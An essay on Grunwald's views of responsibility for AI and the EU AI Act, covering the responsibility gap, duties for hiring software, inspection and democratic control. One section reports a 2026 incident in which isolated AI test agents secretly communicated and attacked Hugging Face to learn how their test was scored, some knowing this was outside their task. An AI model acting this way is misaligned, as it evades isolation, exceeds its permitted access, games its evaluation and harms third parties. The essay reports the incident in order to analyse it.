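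Human review can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The American researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A caseworker with three minutes for each file is in that position. The Council's condition is that the person at the end must be able to take responsibility, as well as obliged to. That person therefore needs time, training and access to the evidence, which EU rules on human oversight cannot provide merely by naming a reviewer.

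### Agents without minds and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can be a moral agent even if it has no mind, free will or responsibility. They count a system as a moral agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, can change the rules by which it does so, and can cause good or harm through its actions. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level at which one describes it. For example, Grunwald can correctly describe a trading program as calculating, while a regulator can correctly describe the same program as having sold shares.

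This disagreement with the Council is partly about words, since neither side thinks the machine is responsible, but the choice of words has practical effects. Floridi and Sanders's terms make it easy to identify a system as the source of harm, and to modify it or shut it down, before anyone has worked out who is to blame. Grunwald would worry that the manufacturer could then avoid responsibility. The risk is real, but their view still allows the manufacturer of a harmful system to be found negligent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the harder question of whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

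Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that complex computer technologies create a responsibility gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his argument, the less people can directly control or intervene in what these technologies do, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. We normally blame people for things they could have foreseen and prevented. The developers of a learning system do not write the rules it ends up with, and its users may be unable to inspect them. If the system does harm that none of these people could foresee or control, it seems unfair to blame any of them.

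Grunwald's position that machines cannot bear responsibility helps create this gap, because if they could, a machine could be blamed when no person can. He therefore also has to show that people always remain responsible.

The Council points out that people can be negligent about results they did not intend but could have recognised, which supplies part of what he needs. A company that knows its system sometimes behaves unpredictably, and connects it to a hospital's drug supply anyway, has foreseen enough to be negligent, even if it did not foresee the exact harm. The law can go further and make someone pay without being at fault, as German law does with the keepers of cars and pets. That would compensate the victims, but it would not show that anyone had acted wrongly. There would therefore still be nobody to blame where developers had taken every reasonable precaution and the harm was of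 a kind that nobody had considered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Grunwald has good reason to say that machines cannot bear responsibility, at least for today's systems. But he also treats every apparent loss of control as a decision that people have handed over, which does not follow. A machine that cannot bear responsibility could still produce outcomes that nobody chose, just as a driver can lose control of a car on ice, although the ice has no will and the driver never decided to give up control.

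In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. No person had chosen the target, whether or not the agents themselves had intentions.

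California's lawsuit nevertheless supports Grunwald's view of responsibility. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and refused to let anyone "pass off the blame to machines", according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested its models without proper safeguards. If a court agrees, there is no responsibility gap, because people at the company chose to take the risk, even though they did not intend the break-in.

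*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times while testing them. How much this helps California depends on how many of the incidents happened before July. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to unequal treatment, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

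## Grunwald's view of the EU AI Act and democratic control

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the first comprehensive law to set duties for AI before harm occurs. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed rating AI systems by criticality, meaning their potential for harm in a given use. It wanted to ban the most critical systems, set conditions for others and leave the rest alone. Grunwald commented on this draft in *The systems need a regular technical examination* (2021), an interview with acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, and explained why he thought such ratings were not enough. The Council and the European Parliament changed the draft before adopting it, so his remarks do not apply directly to the final law, but the specific demands he made can be compared with its text.

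### Rating a system by its use

Grunwald says that a system's criticality depends on who uses it, and on how, where and when they use it. Assessors can estimate the risks of the uses they have in mind, but people will find other uses, some welcome and some harmful. A low rating is only a first assumption that the potential for harm is low. He calls it "by no means synonymous with harmlessness", because whether a system is harmless becomes clear only when people use it.

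The Act also starts from how AI is used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a group of high-risk uses that includes scoring exams, assessing credit and sorting CVs. Some other systems have light transparency duties, and the large majority of AI systems have none.

But the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, usually states what it is for. A personnel manager might paste 200 CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the ten best candidates, although its maker never sold it for recruitment. Under the Act, a company that puts a general system to a high-risk use can be treated as its new provider, with all of a provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original maker to supply documents and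 technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. If the terms of use contain such an exclusion, the personnel department could be left with duties that it does not know about and cannot fulfil.

A general chatbot has no single use to rate, so the Council and Parliament added a chapter on the models behind such systems. According to *AI Act der Europäischen Union* ("The European Union's AI Act"), a guide from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, developers must document how they trained and tested a model and show that they respect copyright. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations face stricter rules, for example on cybersecurity. Critics object that computing power alone is a poor measure of risk. Developers at least know this figure before anyone uses the model, but regulators can't use it to predict what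 will happen in hiring.

The ninth ban, added by the 2026 amendment, deals better with Grunwald's worry about unforeseen uses. It covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems made for this purpose and to any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't escape the ban by saying it intended a different use. Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots in hiring, since it is predictable that managers would use them this way.

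### The duties for software that ranks applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks 200 applicants for a job. Under the Act, the company has to manage the software's risks for as long as it is in use and train it on representative data that is as free of errors and bias as possible. If past hires were mostly men, the company would have to check whether the software has learned to rank men higher. It must also document the software, build in automatic event logging, write clear instructions, make the software accurate and secure enough, and run a quality management system. It then has to establish that the software meets these requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and enter the software in an EU database.

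*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The experiments with radiologists suggest that awareness will not be enough, and a ranking makes the problem worse. A recruiter who reads only the top twenty CVs may notice a weak candidate in tenth place, but she will never see a good one whom the software ranked 180th. To catch such errors, employers would also have to read a random sample from the bottom of the list.

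### A TÜV for AI

Grunwald's central demand is regular inspection of AI systems. He says people trust a car because its brakes and steering work, and because institutions vouch for them, including the manufacturer, the garage and the TÜV (the German associations that inspect cars regularly). He likewise wants AI systems to be approved, shown to work reliably and checked regularly by "some kind of TÜV".

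Under the Act, however, the company that sells the ranking software assesses it itself. Of the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside body in the assessment. Plattform Lernende Systeme attributes this to a shortage of expertise and standards in the institutions that could do the work. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked. The company also monitors the software after selling it. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Authorities can investigate and people can complain to them, but no outside body inspects the software every two years.

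The comparison with cars has limits because inspectors can measure brakes against a fixed value, but nobody has agreed on one for a fair ranking. Fairness could mean that men and women reach the shortlist in proportion to their applications, or that the software makes equally few mistakes about each, and a system may pass one test and fail the other. In Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023) ("How well can the EU regulate AI?"), a debate among German and Austrian experts, the legal scholar Christian Djeffal called it a mistake to think that companies and bodies like the TÜV can grasp the social relevance of new systems on their own, and he wanted users and citizens to take part in risk management. Grunwald would presumably agree, given his views on inclusion, though he did not mention them when he asked for a TÜV.

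Software is easier to inspect than cars in one respect, because every copy of a program is the same. One thorough test can cover thousands of employers, whereas the TÜV has to examine each car. Independent inspection may therefore be cheaper than it sounds, but any fault the inspectors miss will affect all those employers.

### Learning after approval

Grunwald points out that AI systems, unlike conventional software, can change unpredictably through machine learning. Assessors therefore have to consider what a system might learn by mistake, and developers may need to build in limits on its learning.

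Under the Act, a provider who fundamentally changes a high-risk system has to assess it again. Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The exemption is sensible, because without it software that learns every week would need a new assessment every week. But a provider can't determine unintended learning in advance, so the exemption should not cover it.

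It may be hard to tell the two apart in practice. Suppose the company documents that its software will learn from recruiters' choices. Recruiters then pass over applicants with career gaps, and the software starts to mark down parents who stayed home with small children. The company planned the learning but not this result. A court might decide whether the exemption applies, but somebody would have to notice the change first, and the Act leaves most of the monitoring to the company.

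Many systems built on language models change mainly when the supplier installs a new model. These changes are easier to regulate because an inspector could test the new version before employers receive it.

### What applies in December 2026

The seller of the ranking software does not yet have to meet any of the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring software and other stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An applicant whom the software rejects this month can rely on older laws, but the Commission considers these insufficient for AI.

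Other parts of the Act do apply. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth on 2 December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Since 2 December, providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video have also had to mark the output as artificial.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn general duties such as adequate accuracy into requirements a company can test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards from two European organisations in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

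The transition rules also give companies a reason to leave old software unchanged. A ranking program that is on sale before December 2027 stays exempt until the company that provides it significantly changes the design, and the company can keep selling copies to new employers. If the company redesigns the program to remove a bias, it may have to meet every duty at once. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

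### Changes that no single product causes

Even if all of its duties applied, the Act would mostly judge one product at a time. In Naratek's 2022 interview *Identifying technology risks in time*, Grunwald says he expects the greatest changes to come from digitalisation as a social process, not from individual fields such as AI or robotics. He thinks this process calls into question the whole social structure and even people's image of themselves. He also addresses this theme in a 2019 article on gradual shifts between people, technology and society and in a 2023 essay, "Allmähliche Disruptionen mit KI?" ("Gradual disruptions with AI?"). Many small changes can add up to a disruption, although disruptions are usually sudden.

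Hiring could change in this way. If only one employer uses software to rank applicants, people it treats badly can apply elsewhere. But if most employers buy from the same two or three suppliers, an applicant whom one program marks down may rank low almost everywhere. Applicants will start to write their CVs for the software, and recruiters will get out of practice at judging them. Every product could pass its assessment, and no single provider would have caused the result.

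The Act is badly suited to such changes partly for the good reason that a decision to restrict an AI system, like an environmental impact assessment, has to stand up in court. If the company sues, the authority has to show what is wrong with that particular product. Some users of high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, has to develop a questionnaire for this, including an automated tool. A questionnaire makes assessments quicker and easier to compare, but it covers only what its drafters thought to ask.

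An exploratory technology assessment could examine what is happening to hiring as a whole. Its findings could give a parliament reasons to change the conditions for everyone, for instance by requiring large employers to let people apply without going through the software.

### Ethics codes and elected bodies

Grunwald wants elected bodies to make choices about technology. He rejects technological determinism, so he thinks there are always alternatives, and he thinks choosing between them for everyone requires a democratic mandate. In Grunwald and Frigo, he says that bringing technology assessment to parliaments makes sense only if one assumes that parliaments have a role in governing technology.

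The history of the Act supports Grunwald's view that there are alternatives, since the technology determined neither the draft rules on emotion recognition nor the final ones. In the 2022 interview he warned that software which detects people's emotions threatens privacy and perhaps human rights. The EU's draft at the time imposed only transparency duties on such systems, as the magazine noted below the interview. The final Act bans them in workplaces and schools and classifies other emotion recognition systems as high-risk.

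Grunwald argues that voluntary ethics codes, which companies often propose instead of laws, can only complement democratic decisions. He has long doubted how much voluntary ethical conduct can achieve. In 2000 he published "Against over-estimating the role of ethics in technology", and in 2010 he argued against the "privatisation" of sustainability, holding that ecologically correct consumption cannot save the environment. The same reasoning applies to hiring software. A supplier that skips testing for bias can charge less than one that pays for it, and a rejected applicant will find it hard to enforce either company's code of ethics.

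Voluntary rules work better when a law backs them. Developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties, so the code complements the law, as Grunwald wants. The AI Pact, through which the Commission invites companies to meet the Act's main duties early, is weaker. The duties on hiring software do not apply until December 2027, and the Pact has to substitute for them until then.

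Technical standards are harder to reconcile with his position. Legislators decided that training data should not lead to discrimination, but left much of the detail to unelected standards organisations. A committee that decides how far error rates may differ between men and women is making a political choice. The Commission reviews the standards, but once it has published them, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

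Democratic control can also be lenient. The Parliament and the Council, which have the mandate Grunwald asks for, voted to postpone the duties. He could criticise them if they had ignored other options, but his theory gives him no reason to call the delay illegitimate just because it weakens protection.

### The burden on companies and the reach of the law

Many critics think the Act costs companies too much. In the Meinungsbarometer.info debate, researchers led by Marlies Temper of the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria expected that costs and even an unfounded fear of fines would hold back start-ups that cannot afford legal advice. Armand Zorn, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, said he heard this fear mostly from established businesses and big technology companies. He cited Commission estimates that only 5–15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. That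 is reassuring for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a start-up whose only product is hiring software, which the Act treats as high-risk.

In its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Union conceded that the burden was heavier than expected, but blamed late standards and slow preparations in member states rather than the duties themselves. Raposo (2026) disagrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time through changes that are "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right that the changes leave the duties for hiring software the same, apart from simpler paperwork for smaller companies.

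It is less clear that the duties are excessive. The bigger problem may be that a small supplier will pay for documentation that no outsider has to check before the product goes on sale, so the documentation will give customers little more reason to trust the product. The inspections Grunwald wants would cost more, but they would give a good supplier a seal to show customers.

Critics also doubt whether European law can control global companies. In the 2022 interview Grunwald called for regulating large corporations' new technologies early. The corporations that lead in AI are mostly American or Chinese. Zorn expected companies that want to sell in Europe to follow the Act worldwide. The amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can demand information and access to these systems, impose fines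 and have a product withdrawn from the European market.

But inspectors under the AI Act may enter only premises inside the EU, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. If OpenAI had not yet released the models behind the Hugging Face attack, the Act would probably not have covered the test, even if it had taken place in Europe. The EU could remove that exemption for tests in Europe, but it cannot legislate for a laboratory in California, and there is no world parliament that could.
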